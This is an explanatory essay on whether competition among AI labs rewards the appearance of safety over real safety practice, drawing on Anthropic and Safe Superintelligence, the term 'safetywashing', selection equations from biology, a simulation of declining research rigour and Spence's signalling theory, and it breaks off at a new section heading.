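# Whether competition among AI labs rewards displayed safety over actual safety practice

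## What AI labs show, what they do, and who rewards them

AI labs are companies that train large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful compete to build the most capable models, and the heads of at least two of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have warned that the technology could be catastrophic if people handle it badly. Investors, job applicants, customers and officials therefore have reason to care how carefully a lab works, but mostly they cannot find out, because testing, security work and arguments over whether to delay a release happen inside the company. They judge instead by pledges, published policies, reports and reputation. Competition on those terms may favour the labs that are most careful or the labs that appear to be, and it is an open question how far those are the same labs.

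Displayed safety is what outsiders can see of a lab's care, including its pledges, published policies, safety reports, statements and reputation. Safety practice is what the lab does to prevent harm, whether or not anyone sees it, including testing, security, staffing, and delaying or stopping work. Safety outcomes are the harms, near misses and model failures that occur or are avoided.

Suppose a lab publishes a promise to test each new model, before release, for whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. The promise and the summary of results that the lab publishes later are displayed safety. The practice is how the lab does the testing, including how many specialists it hired, how many days they had, whether they worked on a version of the model with its refusals switched off, and whether anyone could hold the launch over a bad result. The outcome is what the tests caught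 and what they missed. For example, the specialists might get a usable protocol out of the model and the engineers might fix the problem, or the specialists might miss it and someone outside the lab might find it months after launch.

A lab could technically keep this promise by hiring two contractors for an afternoon. Thorough testing can even make a lab look worse when labs publish their results, because a team that searches for a month will usually find more failures than a team that searches for a day. It is also hard to judge labs quickly by outcomes, because catastrophes are rare and a careless lab can go years without one. Still, displayed safety can reflect or support actual practice. An honest test report shows work the lab has done, and employees can hold their managers to a public promise.

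Anthropic announced a similar promise in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). The company planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a capability threshold only if safety standards could be met, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. The plan became the Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It may contain a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or release if the safeguards are inadequate. Until a model reaches the threshold, a promise about future models can only be a display of safety.

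### Two labs with safety in their founding statements

A safety-founded lab is one whose founders gave developing AI more safely as a main reason for starting it. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are the clearest examples.

According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice president for research in late 2020 along with six senior colleagues, and together they founded Anthropic early in 2021. Seven more OpenAI staff soon followed. The founders put less on record than the common account, in which they walked out over safety. Anthropic's launch announcement (2021) described it as "an AI safety and research company" and set out work on reliability, on tools for making models interpretable, and on building human feedback into AI systems, but did not mention a dispute at OpenAI. When Perrigo asked Amodei why he had left, he talked about trust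 and shared values and declined to say whether he had distrusted anyone. The claim that he distrusted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came from an unnamed person who had spoken with him at the time.

The announcement also emphasized capability. Amodei said the goal was research that would let the company "build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. The announcement contains no promise to avoid building powerful models, so it would not support an accusation that Anthropic broke a founding promise by building them.

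Anthropic gave a fuller rationale two years later in *Core views*. It argued that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so anyone who puts safety first has to work with frontier systems. It acknowledged that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. By this argument, safety work requires large models, which require money, so a lab founded for safety comes to need the good opinion of people who cannot see its internal practices.

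Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, as Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune. The company's one-page founding statement commits it to one product, a safe superintelligence, and to raising capabilities "as fast as possible" provided that safety stays ahead. The founders add that their business model insulates safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures. They name no threshold, test or outside evaluator, so the page contains no commitment that an outsider could later show they had broken.

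Two years on, the company had no product on the market and had given no public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. If the estimates are right, the company's insulation from commercial pressure was weakening before it had sold anything.

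### Who does the rewarding

Four groups judge a lab by what it displays and reward it accordingly. They are called receivers here because they receive the lab's signals.

Investors give AI labs money, and those that are chipmakers or cloud companies also provide computing power. They can ask for more information than the public gets, but they will look first at whatever affects their returns. Nvidia agreed to back Safe Superintelligence only after getting "rare access" to its secret research, according to Exame's report on the companies' announcement. Nothing in the report indicates that Nvidia also examined how the lab tests for danger.

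Employees give labs their labour, and at the frontier a few dozen people can matter a great deal. Applicants see roughly what the public sees, plus whatever friends inside the lab tell them. Anthropic states its commitment to compete on safety on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. Once hired, employees see safety practice first-hand, at least in their part of the company, and can quit over it. Of the groups that reward labs, only employees routinely see displayed safety first and actual practice later.

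Customers reward labs with revenue. They can see whether a product makes things up, leaks data, refuses reasonable requests or fails under heavy use, and may judge this better than any inspector. But a bank that uses a model to summarise contracts can't tell how thoroughly the lab tested whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, and has little commercial reason to ask. So the market can reward the kind of safety that amounts to reliability while barely rewarding tests for weapons risks.

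Officials give or withhold contracts, permissions, lighter rules and a hearing when laws are being written. They see published frameworks, what labs tell them in meetings, and testimony such as Amodei's before US senators in July 2023. Unlike the other groups, officials can acquire the legal power to demand evidence. This would allow verification, a check of a lab's claims by someone with access to evidence the lab does not control. Without that power, officials depend on the same pledges and reports as everyone else.

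### What selection means for a handful of companies

In biology, selection favours traits that help their bearers leave more descendants. Here the word has a looser meaning, because labs do not reproduce and there are very few of them. Selection favours a lab when it grows, when good people join it, when rivals copy it, or when its staff leave to start similar labs. It works against a lab that shrinks, loses its researchers or has to sell itself to a larger company.

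The favourable kinds have all occurred. Anthropic grew from roughly 50 people in 2022 to around 500 in 2024, and Perrigo notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released policies similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Former OpenAI staff started both of the labs above that were founded on safety. But with so few companies, luck and personality have a large influence. Exame attributed Safe Superintelligence's valuation of roughly $32 billion to Sutskever's name, and that much fame can outweigh any effect of how carefully the lab works.

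Outsiders can reward only what they see. A safety test that no outsider hears about brings the lab no reward unless it improves the product, makes a report more convincing or prevents an accident. If careful labs also tend to have the best displays of safety, rewarding display will also reward careful practice. Otherwise, the rewards may go to labs that put their time into more visible work.

Competition can reward the appearance of safety without anyone lying. Suppose researchers at two labs hold honest but different views of how to make AI safe, and one lab's work produces striking public demonstrations while the other's produces long, dull audits. Money and recruits may flow to the first lab because its work looks more impressive. Individuals can also drift towards work that merely looks useful. In a comment on *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a forum user called MathiasKB described leaving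 a well-paid job for AI policy work in the European Parliament and later realising that the aim had been to do something that looked like a contribution to AI safety. MathiasKB thought most of the people they spoke to in the field were making similar errors. This is one person's impression, but the mechanism it describes would persist even in a company full of sincere people.

### The "race to the top" and the case against it

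Anthropic's founders think competition can make AI safer. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values to "ignite a race to the top on safety", in which developers must compete to build the safest and most secure systems. If a lab that takes safety seriously stayed at the frontier and did well commercially, customers, recruits and officials would come to expect the same care from its rivals, who would have to match it or lose ground. Jack Clark, a co-founder, summarized the idea as "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money." Amodei told Perrigo that he hoped the company's voluntary limits would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation.

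The best evidence for this view in 2024 was that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed with policies of their own. That is real influence, and a company that has published a threshold has at least exposed itself to embarrassment. However, the policies show only that the rivals copied a document, and don't establish whether they also copied the testing.

Anthropic's descriptions of the market are also in some tension. Its list of values includes the claim that safe systems are a shared responsibility "and the market agrees". Yet in the TIME profile Amodei likened the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Perrigo summarised the comparison as meaning that the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible behaviour. The two positions are compatible if the race to the top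 is a plan to change what the market rewards, in which case the line about the market expresses a hope more than a finding.

The episode behind Amodei's comparison partly supports both sides. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic could have released a chatbot, the first Claude, but chose to keep testing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo judged that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and reported that many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money. So a costly safety practice did improve Anthropic's reputation, as the optimists would predict, but it did not prevent the race that Amodei had wanted to avoid. Outsiders could confirm only that Anthropic had not released Claude. They had to rely on the company for the reasons, and it wrote in *Core views* that it had kept Claude for safety research and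 began to deploy it once the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed.

One critic of the thesis, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that the labs had set up "a process that could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". He didn't object to the policies themselves but wanted governments to set the thresholds. Another critic, the researcher Andy Matuschak, objected to the reasoning in *Core views*. In his notes on the essay, *Anthropic*, he complained that it left out the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of whom would gain from going faster, and did not explain why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. The essay does warn that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, but it presents this as a danger in the world at large, which doesn't quite answer his criticism.

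Other critics start from the cost of competing at the frontier. Amodei expected a frontier model in 2024 to cost about $1 billion to train. Only very large backers can pay for that, and a backer who suspects that a lab might withhold a finished model for reasons of conscience has an incentive to fund a less scrupulous one. On this argument, a lab keeps its unusual governance and safety policies only as long as they don't interfere with revenue. In May 2026, Dubach's *Two Anthropics* divided the company's original thesis into two parts. Dubach thought the claim that safety-minded labs must remain at the frontier was "doing fine", but that the race to the top was in conflict with the company Anthropic had become.

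Both camps accept that the people judging labs reward what they can see. They disagree about what a rival has to do to look as safe as the leader. Competition over appearances will improve safety practice if looking safe takes months of real testing and the occasional postponed launch, but not if a well-written policy and a named safety team are enough, because rivals will then do only that much.

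### Where the word "safetywashing" came from

Safetywashing means presenting work or a company as making AI safer when it does little or nothing to make AI safer. Scholl proposed the word in July 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He modelled it on greenwashing, and his opening example was the oil company Chevron, which spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on advertisements about it. He warned in a footnote that the figures seemed to come from a book hostile to Chevron. He argued that as AI alignment drew more money and attention, more people would have reason to pass off their projects as helpful to it. Scholl may have popularised the term more than coined it, since one commenter remembered hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter.

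Scholl's one example from AI was a start-up that wanted to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the safest path to general intelligence. He guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted that he had spoken to nobody there and had only read its website. He was therefore judging the company's practice from its display, like any other receiver.

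A commenter named Valentine traced the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. Another, jimrandomh, doubted that an intelligent reader would fall for the start-up's claim. He expected safetywashing to work on politicians and the public, and to help some researchers feel better about their jobs.

The term spread, and later posts that link to *Safetywashing* include one on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023 and an attack on AI evaluation regimes in March 2026. Forum commenters objected to the term in early 2023. They argued that there is no agreed way to measure whether a lab is going about safety correctly, as there is for a company's carbon emissions. Some researchers find the arguments about human extinction weak and work on biased outputs or faulty medical diagnoses instead. The commenters said this work makes AI safer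 in the plain sense of the word, and that the new term would let people with other priorities call these researchers frauds. The reply was that someone who believes those harms matter most still differs from a company that works on them because the harder problem looks too hard, and then calls the result "safety".

The objection has merit, and it applies to work central to the field. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made chatbots better behaved and also easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged that people in the field often debate whether developing the technique "really" was safety research, and maintained that it was. Anyone alleging safetywashing therefore needs to specify which harm they mean. Andrew Critch, commenting under Scholl's post, suggested saying "existential safety" when that is what people mean.

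In the same thread, Dan Hendrycks offered a questionnaire for authors to attach to any paper that claims to reduce existential risk, requiring them to explain how. Another commenter had filled in similar forms as a psychology student and remembered that most people did what they had already planned, then bent their answers to fit just before the deadline. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that a specific written claim at least gives critics something to attack, unlike vague talk.

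Hendrycks later worked on a more quantitative check, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). They found that scores on popular machine-learning benchmarks correlate strongly with model scale, which suggests that most of these tests measure the same general capability. They used a statistical decomposition of benchmark scores to isolate that common factor, and asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything else. If a safety benchmark measures only general capability, a lab can report a better safety score just because it trained a bigger model.

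## A model of selection on two linked traits

Rewarding labs for displaying safety can also improve actual safety practice if careful labs tend to have the best displays. How strong that tendency has to be depends on how much safety practice disadvantages a lab in competition. Biologists have an equation for a similar problem, in which selection on one trait also changes another. It applies to AI labs too, with some awkward exceptions.

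The simplest version of the model comes from animal breeding. A farmer who breeds only from the heaviest cattle will get calves that grow heavier than the old herd average but usually lighter than their parents, because part of the parents' weight came from good pasture, which calves do not inherit. Breeders therefore predict the calves' advantage over the old average by multiplying the parents' advantage by the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that is inherited. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, describes how Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold adapted this rule to wild populations, where nobody picks the parents and the chance of surviving changes gradually with the trait. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, separated selection, which happens within a generation, from the response to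 it, which depends on what the next generation inherits.

With two traits, each one's change is a sum of two parts. Writing d for a lab's display and p for its practice, the change in average practice over one round of growth and copying is

change in p = G_dp × β_d + G_pp × β_p

The β terms are selection gradients, which measure how much a lab's growth, relative to the average lab, changes with one trait while its other traits stay fixed. So β_d is the reward for looking safer without being more careful, and β_p is the reward or penalty for being more careful without looking any different.

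The G terms describe differences between labs that are inherited, either by labs that copy them or by labs that their former staff start. G_pp is the variance of these differences in practice. G_dp is the covariance of display and practice, which is positive when labs that pass on strong displays also tend to pass on strong practice. G_dp × β_d is the change in practice caused by rewards for display, and G_pp × β_p is the change caused by practice's own advantages and disadvantages.

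### When display pulls practice along

In this invented example, both inherited variances, G_dd and G_pp, are scaled to 1, so the covariance is a correlation between −1 and 1. We set β_d to 0.3, so one more unit of display raises a lab's growth by 30% of the average. We set β_p to −0.1 because testing uses staff and weeks that a rival spends on its product. A gradient of 0.3 is strong selection by the standards of wild animals. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) reports an average gradient of 0.16 across thousands of estimates, and says the true average could be as low as 0.05 after allowing for sampling error.

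| Covariance of display and practice | Change in display | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| one third | +0.27 | 0 |
| 0.2 | +0.28 | −0.04 |

When the covariance G_dp is 0.6, selection for display raises practice by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the penalty for practice lowers it by 0.1, and practice rises by 0.08 overall. When the covariance is 0.2, selection for display adds only 0.06, so practice falls by 0.04. Practice rises only if the covariance is above one third, which is the penalty for practice divided by the reward for display. In these units, a lab with one more unit of practice has, on average, G_dp more units of display, and the reward for that extra display must exceed the penalty for the extra practice.

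Displayed safety rises in every row, slightly faster where actual practice is falling. An investor or official who follows only pledges and reports would think the industry was getting safer in all three cases.

Stronger rewards for display help practice when the covariance between the two is positive. If β_d doubled to 0.6, the threshold covariance above which practice rises would drop to one sixth, and practice would rise by 0.02 even at a covariance of 0.2. Anthropic's "race to the top" needs roughly these conditions, in which customers and recruits care so much about safety that even a weak link between display and practice raises practice. It fails if the covariance is negative, because rewards for display then reduce practice. This could happen if labs have a fixed safety budget and each researcher assigned to a public report is taken off internal testing.

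Selection on one trait can outweigh selection on another in real data too. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, analyzes data on 94 of the bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of which were alive. The survivors' thoraxes were on average 0.06 standard deviations smaller than those of the whole group, which looks like weak selection against a large thorax. Yet the selection gradient for thorax size was 0.58, so among bugs alike in their other measurements, a larger thorax improved survival. Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have long wings (the correlation was 0.71), and the gradient for wing length was −0.74, so the disadvantage of long wings roughly cancelled the advantage of a large thorax. Careful AI labs could be in the opposite position if their safety practices slow them down but the good reputation that comes with those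 practices more than makes up for it.

The estimation method treats traits as affecting fitness in parallel. Svensson describes other arrangements, including one where a trait affects fitness only through a second trait that it helps to produce. Safety practice may well work this way, since a lab that has run a serious test has something to put in its report. If so, the covariance between practice and display is partly causal, and it would last as long as real testing remained the easiest way to produce a convincing report.

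### Growth between labs and change inside them

So far labs have changed only through the growth and copying of some at the expense of others. Real labs also change from within, when a chief executive cuts a testing budget or a new head of security doubles one. An equation that George Price developed around 1970 separates the two:

change in mean p = Cov(w, p) / w̄ + E(w × Δp) / w̄

Here w is a lab's growth factor, w̄ is the average growth factor, and Δp is the change in practice inside a lab. Cov and E are the covariance and average across labs. The Cov term is positive when careful labs grow faster than careless ones. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the formula and describes the E term as covering "everything beyond selection".

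Consider three labs that start at equal size.

| Lab | Practice | Growth factor | Share of the industry before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.5 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Mean practice starts at 0.5. The covariance of growth and practice is 0.09. Dividing this by the average growth factor of 1.2 gives 0.075, so selection raises the mean, weighted by the labs' new sizes, to 0.575. If every lab also cuts its practice by 0.1 during the same period, the mean ends at 0.475, below where it started, even though the most careless lab did very badly in the market. Changes inside labs are weighted by the labs' size after growth, so lab A alone could cancel the gain from selection by cutting its practice by 0.18.

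A, the best lab, and B, the middling one, grew equally fast, so all of the improvement came from the decline of C. If C closed, growth would no longer vary with practice, so selection would stop and nothing would offset the effect of further cuts on the mean. Receivers who can recognise only flagrant carelessness would produce about this pattern.

Frank quotes a book in which Nowak and Highfield called the equation "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology", and reports that other critics compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank thinks he was the first to call it a tautology, and he meant this as a description, since the equation is an identity that holds for any two populations with a known mapping between them. He accepts that it does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds. The criticism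 is fair if someone uses the equation to make forecasts about AI labs. It is better used as bookkeeping, to keep an observer from mistaking "the careful labs are winning" for "the industry is becoming more careful".

Lande and Arnold's equation can forecast because it rests on more assumptions than Price's. Rogers shows that the covariance between growth and a trait, which Price also used, equals the difference in average trait value between a breeder's chosen parents and the whole herd. Adding assumptions about inheritance turns this covariance into a prediction for the next generation. The prediction leaves out deliberate change inside labs and takes the G terms as given.

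### How cheaper displays weaken the link

The assumption that G stays constant is the weakest of those over more than one round. Holsinger lists it first among the caveats to a study of garter snakes in which Arnold tried to reconstruct long-term selection from present-day differences. There is a specific reason to expect G_dp to fall among AI labs.

The first labs to publish test results probably did so because they had run tests, so a reader could infer the testing from the report. Then some lab finds that a policy document and a few benchmark scores bring much of the same goodwill. Because it doesn't pay for full testing, that lab grows faster than an equally impressive rival that does, and others copy what seems to have worked. As more labs adopt the cheaper display, outsiders can infer less about a lab's practice from it.

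Suppose that the covariance starts at 0.6 and loses a tenth of its value each round, with the gradients and variances from the earlier example. Practice improves for six rounds, by about 0.24 in total, then falls. After fourteen rounds it is slightly below where it started, while display has risen by 3.7 and is still rising. Anyone who checked during the early rounds would have found that labs with better displays were becoming more careful. They would have had good reason to trust displays, even though displays were already becoming weaker evidence of practice. The rate of decay is arbitrary, but any steady decay towards zero produces the same rise and fall as long as practice remains costly.

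Academic science has a few documented cases of researchers making their work look better with little effort. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Smaldino and McElreath cite a finding that the frequency of the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" in the abstracts of biomedical papers rose by 2,500% or more between 1974 and 2014. They doubt that individual scientists became that much more innovative. They also describe an experiment on the h-index, which scores researchers by how often others cite their papers. The experimenters wrote six fake papers under a false name, filled them with citations to their own work and posted them on a university server. Google Scholar indexed the papers, and the experimenters' scores jumped.

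Smaldino and McElreath connect such cases to Campbell's law, which is related to Goodhart's law and concerns the numbers institutions use to make decisions. They add that a trick invented by a cheat can spread among honest people because those who use it do well.

Some displays are less prone to this decay because they are harder for a careless lab to produce than for a careful one. Signalling theory studies such displays. When a display is equally hard for every lab, the decay depends mostly on how quickly labs invent and copy easier ones.

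### Research groups that publish more by taking less care

Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation to show that this kind of selection can ruin a profession even when its members are honest. In it, 100 academic research groups compete on publications. Each group has an effort level from 1 to 100, which measures how much care it takes to avoid false results, and every group starts at 75. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. One in ten of the hypotheses they test is true, and groups detect a true one 80% of the time. Journals accept positive findings on new hypotheses and reject negative ones.

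After every round, the program picks ten groups at random and removes the oldest, then picks ten more and lets the one with the best publication record found a new group. The new group inherits its parent's effort, with a 1% chance of a small random change. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation for a million rounds, 50 times for each setting. Effort fell towards the minimum, even though no group decides to lower its standards.

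Under the model's formulas, a group at the starting effort of 75 starts a new study in about 63% of rounds and wrongly confirms 5% of the false hypotheses it tests. A group at the minimum effort of 1 starts a study every round and wrongly confirms 67%, so it publishes between eight and nine times as many papers. About 36% of the published findings are false at the starting effort, and 88% at the minimum.

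Smaldino and McElreath then allowed groups to repeat one another's studies, under conditions very favourable to replication. Journals accepted every replication, each was worth half as much as a new finding, and a group whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed. In separate runs, they fixed the share of replications at up to half of all studies, which slowed the decline but did not stop it.

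To find out why such heavy penalties failed, they compared groups at an effort of 75 with groups at 15, with no inheritance. When replication was common enough, the careful groups did better on average. But some careless groups escaped detection by luck, and these had the highest scores. Since the top scorers founded most of the new groups, average scores had little effect on which kind of group spread. AI investment may be similarly concentrated in a few leading labs. If so, a penalty that makes carelessness unprofitable for the typical lab might still leave it profitable for the labs that attract most of the money.

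An independent reconstruction of the model reproduced its main result. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports that a programmer rebuilt the model from its written description before looking at the original code. Smaldino and McElreath joined only later, to discuss the results. Effort again fell and false positives again rose to 67%. However, a bug in the original program had prevented a group's own replication rate from affecting its success. With the bug fixed, replication spread to nearly all research after about 730,000 rounds, then declined. Effort fell as replication spread, because journals accepted every replication whatever its quality, and sloppy ones were quicker to do. Officials who reward AI labs for the number of safety evaluations they publish might similarly get more evaluations done with less care.

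Evidence from actual science is thinner. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. For small effects, power averaged 0.24 and did not improve between 1960 and 2011, despite decades of articles urging researchers to raise it. This fits their account, but it also fits ignorance of statistics or a shortage of money for larger studies. They call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

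Later versions of the model reach less pessimistic results by changing what effort does or who gets rewarded. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) lets effort also improve the choice of hypotheses, so that a careful group tests ideas with up to a 25% chance of being true and a careless one tests ideas with a 1% chance. The model then has a stable state with high effort and few false positives as well as the bad one, and a population's starting point determines which it reaches. Giving every group good hypotheses regardless of effort did not help. Effort survived only when groups needed it to get something that journals rewarded. Similarly, AI labs could keep doing safety work that also improves their products, even if nobody rewards safety itself. Training models on human feedback is a plausible example, but testing whether models can help with biological weapons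 probably isn't.

*Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) added funders to the model. False discoveries fell when funders held a lottery among groups whose methods passed a minimum standard, and fell further when journals also published negative results and peer review improved. Without funders who selected for rigour, the publishing reforms could still make the published literature more reliable but were less likely to improve research practices. The equivalent among AI labs would be better safety reports with little change in safety practices.

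Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) tested audits in another version of the model, in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*. The auditors removed a group if its false-positive rate was in the worst third. Without audits, only 0.2% of simulations avoided the collapse. Auditing 1.35% of papers saved 71% of simulations, and auditing 1.94% saved 95%.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that auditors could see each group's true error rate, although adding random errors of about 20% to their counts made little difference. Second, Barnett and colleagues assumed that an audited group, its parent and its offspring would all work harder afterwards, and this extra effort was the main source of the benefit. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a small deterrent effect can bring a large benefit than that audits have a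 deterrent effect.

### Where the likeness to AI companies fails

The most useful similarity between academic science and AI labs is that selection can reward appearances without anyone cheating. In both, funders and employers rely on things they can count or read, care slows work, and successful organisations spread their habits. Departing staff also spread those habits, much as graduate students do when they start their own groups.

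But a published paper is the research group's product, while a safety report is only part of what an AI lab produces. Customers also judge the lab's models by using them. Research groups in the simulation lose only points when they are wrong, whereas one serious accident could close an AI lab or bring in regulation that binds all of them. Both differences give careful labs some protection that careful groups in the simulation lack, at least where customers or officials can see the effects of carelessness.

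The model's time scale fits AI labs even less well. Smaldino and McElreath put a research group's expected lifespan at about 100 rounds, so their million rounds cover some 10,000 lifetimes. Anthropic, by comparison, was founded in 2021. Blind inheritance with small random changes could not have altered AI labs much in so few years, so any large shift in their practice since then must have come mainly from people making decisions and copying one another. In Price's terms, most of the change is likely to be within labs.

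Smaldino and McElreath expect that deliberately copying successful groups would only speed the decline. That is a reasonable expectation for junior academics who need jobs, but founders who control a company have more freedom. They can quickly abandon a costly practice, or keep it for years because they believe in it. Anthropic acted on such a belief when it held back the first Claude for some months in 2022. Selection acts after the founders choose, through whether their lab can still raise money. The model can't be used to predict what they will choose.

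### The problem of small numbers

The most serious objection to applying this model to AI is that there are so few labs. *Chapter 17 Notes*, the online notes to an evolution textbook, quote a comparison between natural selection and a casino owner, whose income depends on chance accumulated steadily over a great many bets. A gambler hopes for a few lucky turns. The frontier AI industry, in which a handful of companies each stake billions on a few models, looks more like the gambler.

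Suppose that in the three-lab example, the growth factor of 0.6 had gone to lab A, the most careful, because its best-known researcher left that year, and that B and C had both grown by a factor of 1.5. Mean practice would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.425 instead of rising to 0.575. Under Price's equation, this whole change would count as selection, because the covariance includes growth from any cause. Yet the researcher's departure may have had nothing to do with safety, and the change might reverse the next year.

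Estimating the gradients is even harder. If practice and growth were unrelated, their measured correlation would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in samples of five labs and 0.1 in samples of a hundred. A regression of growth on display and practice estimates three numbers, so with three labs it can fit the data perfectly whether or not either trait affects growth. Even with 94 bugs, Arnold's estimates for two of the four body measurements were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In Barnett and colleagues' simulations of 100 research groups, the collapse began at very different times in different runs, even though the rules were identical.

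More labs would not fully solve the problem, because the equation covers only measured traits, as Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out, and some of what drives growth is not measured. The obvious omission is the capability of a lab's models. A rich lab with excellent engineers can build the best model, hire a large safety team and publish impressive reports. Safety will then appear to drive its growth, even if customers care only about the model.

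Svensson describes the same problem in birds, where males in good condition might both grow long tails and attract more mates. The biologist Malte Andersson tested the tail's effect in long-tailed widowbirds by cutting some males' tails and gluing extra length onto others'. Nobody can randomly assign testing budgets to AI labs, so any causal interpretation of a gradient estimated from their growth remains a hypothesis.

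It is also uncertain what a new or imitating lab inherits, and this may depend on how it acquired the trait. A rival that copies a published safety framework gets only the display. Engineers who leave to start a company know how their old employer ran its tests and can take the practice with them. But they may have left because they disliked that practice, and the new lab would then differ from its parent on purpose, which these models do not allow for. If imitation by rivals is the more common route, displays will spread through the industry faster than the practices that first produced them.

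## When a safety signal stays informative

A careless lab is less likely to imitate a safety display that is harder for it to produce than for a careful lab. The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition exactly for job applicants.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until after hiring them. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones half as much. Education adds nothing to anyone's output. Suppose the employer pays 2 to applicants who have reached a certain level of education and 1 to everybody else. If that level is between 1 and 2 units, only the productive applicants find it worth reaching, which confirms the employer's belief that educated people are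 more productive. Everybody reaches the level if it is below 1 unit, and nobody does if it is above 2.

### A worked example with two kinds of lab

A display separates careful labs from careless ones if the reward for being believed is worth the effort for a careful lab but not for a careless one. Suppose the display is a detailed report on tests for dangerous capabilities. A careful lab has already run the tests and only has to write them up, which takes 4 units of effort. A careless lab must either run the tests or invent results that will get past expert readers, which takes 7. The report then separates the two labs if the reward is worth at least 4 units of effort but less than 7.

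| Reward for being believed | Careful lab's gain from publishing | Careless lab's gain from publishing | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −4 | Nobody |
| 5 | +1 | −2 | Careful labs only |
| 10 | +6 | +3 | Both |

At a reward of 5, only careful labs publish a report, so readers can infer that a lab with a report is careful. At a reward of 10, both kinds of lab publish one, so readers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Only the reward differs between the two rows. A report that distinguishes careful labs when its readers are a few worried researchers may therefore stop doing so once large investments depend on it.

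The last row assumes that readers keep believing every report. Suppose instead that half of all labs are careful, that readers know this, and that they reward a lab in proportion to the chance that it is careful. If every lab published, a report would be worth only 5, less than the 7 it costs a careless lab to fake one. In equilibrium, three in seven careless labs publish. Seven in ten reports then come from careful labs, so a report earns exactly what it costs to fake. Reports are less informative than before, but they still carry some information. If the reward for full belief rises to 14, a report is worth 7 even when every lab publishes. Every careless lab can then publish without a loss, and the reports carry no information.

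Receivers can restore the separation by requiring a more thorough report. One twice as thorough, costing careful labs 8 and careless labs 14, would work at a reward of 10. But careful labs would then spend 8 to convey what they used to convey for 4. Spence noticed the same waste in education, where raising the required level of schooling within the range that works doesn't improve the sorting.

He also found stable outcomes in which everybody acquires the education and the employer learns nothing from it. Applicants still get it because the employer would assume that anyone without it was a poor worker. Published safety frameworks could end up like this, with every lab issuing one because its absence would look alarming. A signal can also fail to distinguish good applicants from poor ones when the available options are too easy or too demanding. If education came only in lumps of one unit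 or three, one unit would be too easy to set the productive applicants apart, and three would be too much even for them. A lab that could show its safety only through a web page or a year's delay would have a similar problem.

Job markets differ from the market for AI labs in two ways. Spence's employer learns how productive people are after hiring them, and corrects any mistaken beliefs before the next round. An investor may hold shares in a lab for years without learning how it tests its models, so a mistaken belief can persist. But labs can build a reputation for honesty, which most job seekers apply too rarely to do. Spence said that, for job seekers, signalling costs serve the purpose that reputation serves for more prominent senders. AI labs are prominent and publish reports to much the same audience several times a year, so one exposed fake would make all the later reports less credible,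 but this deters a careless lab only if somebody is able to expose it.

### Why waste does not make a signal honest

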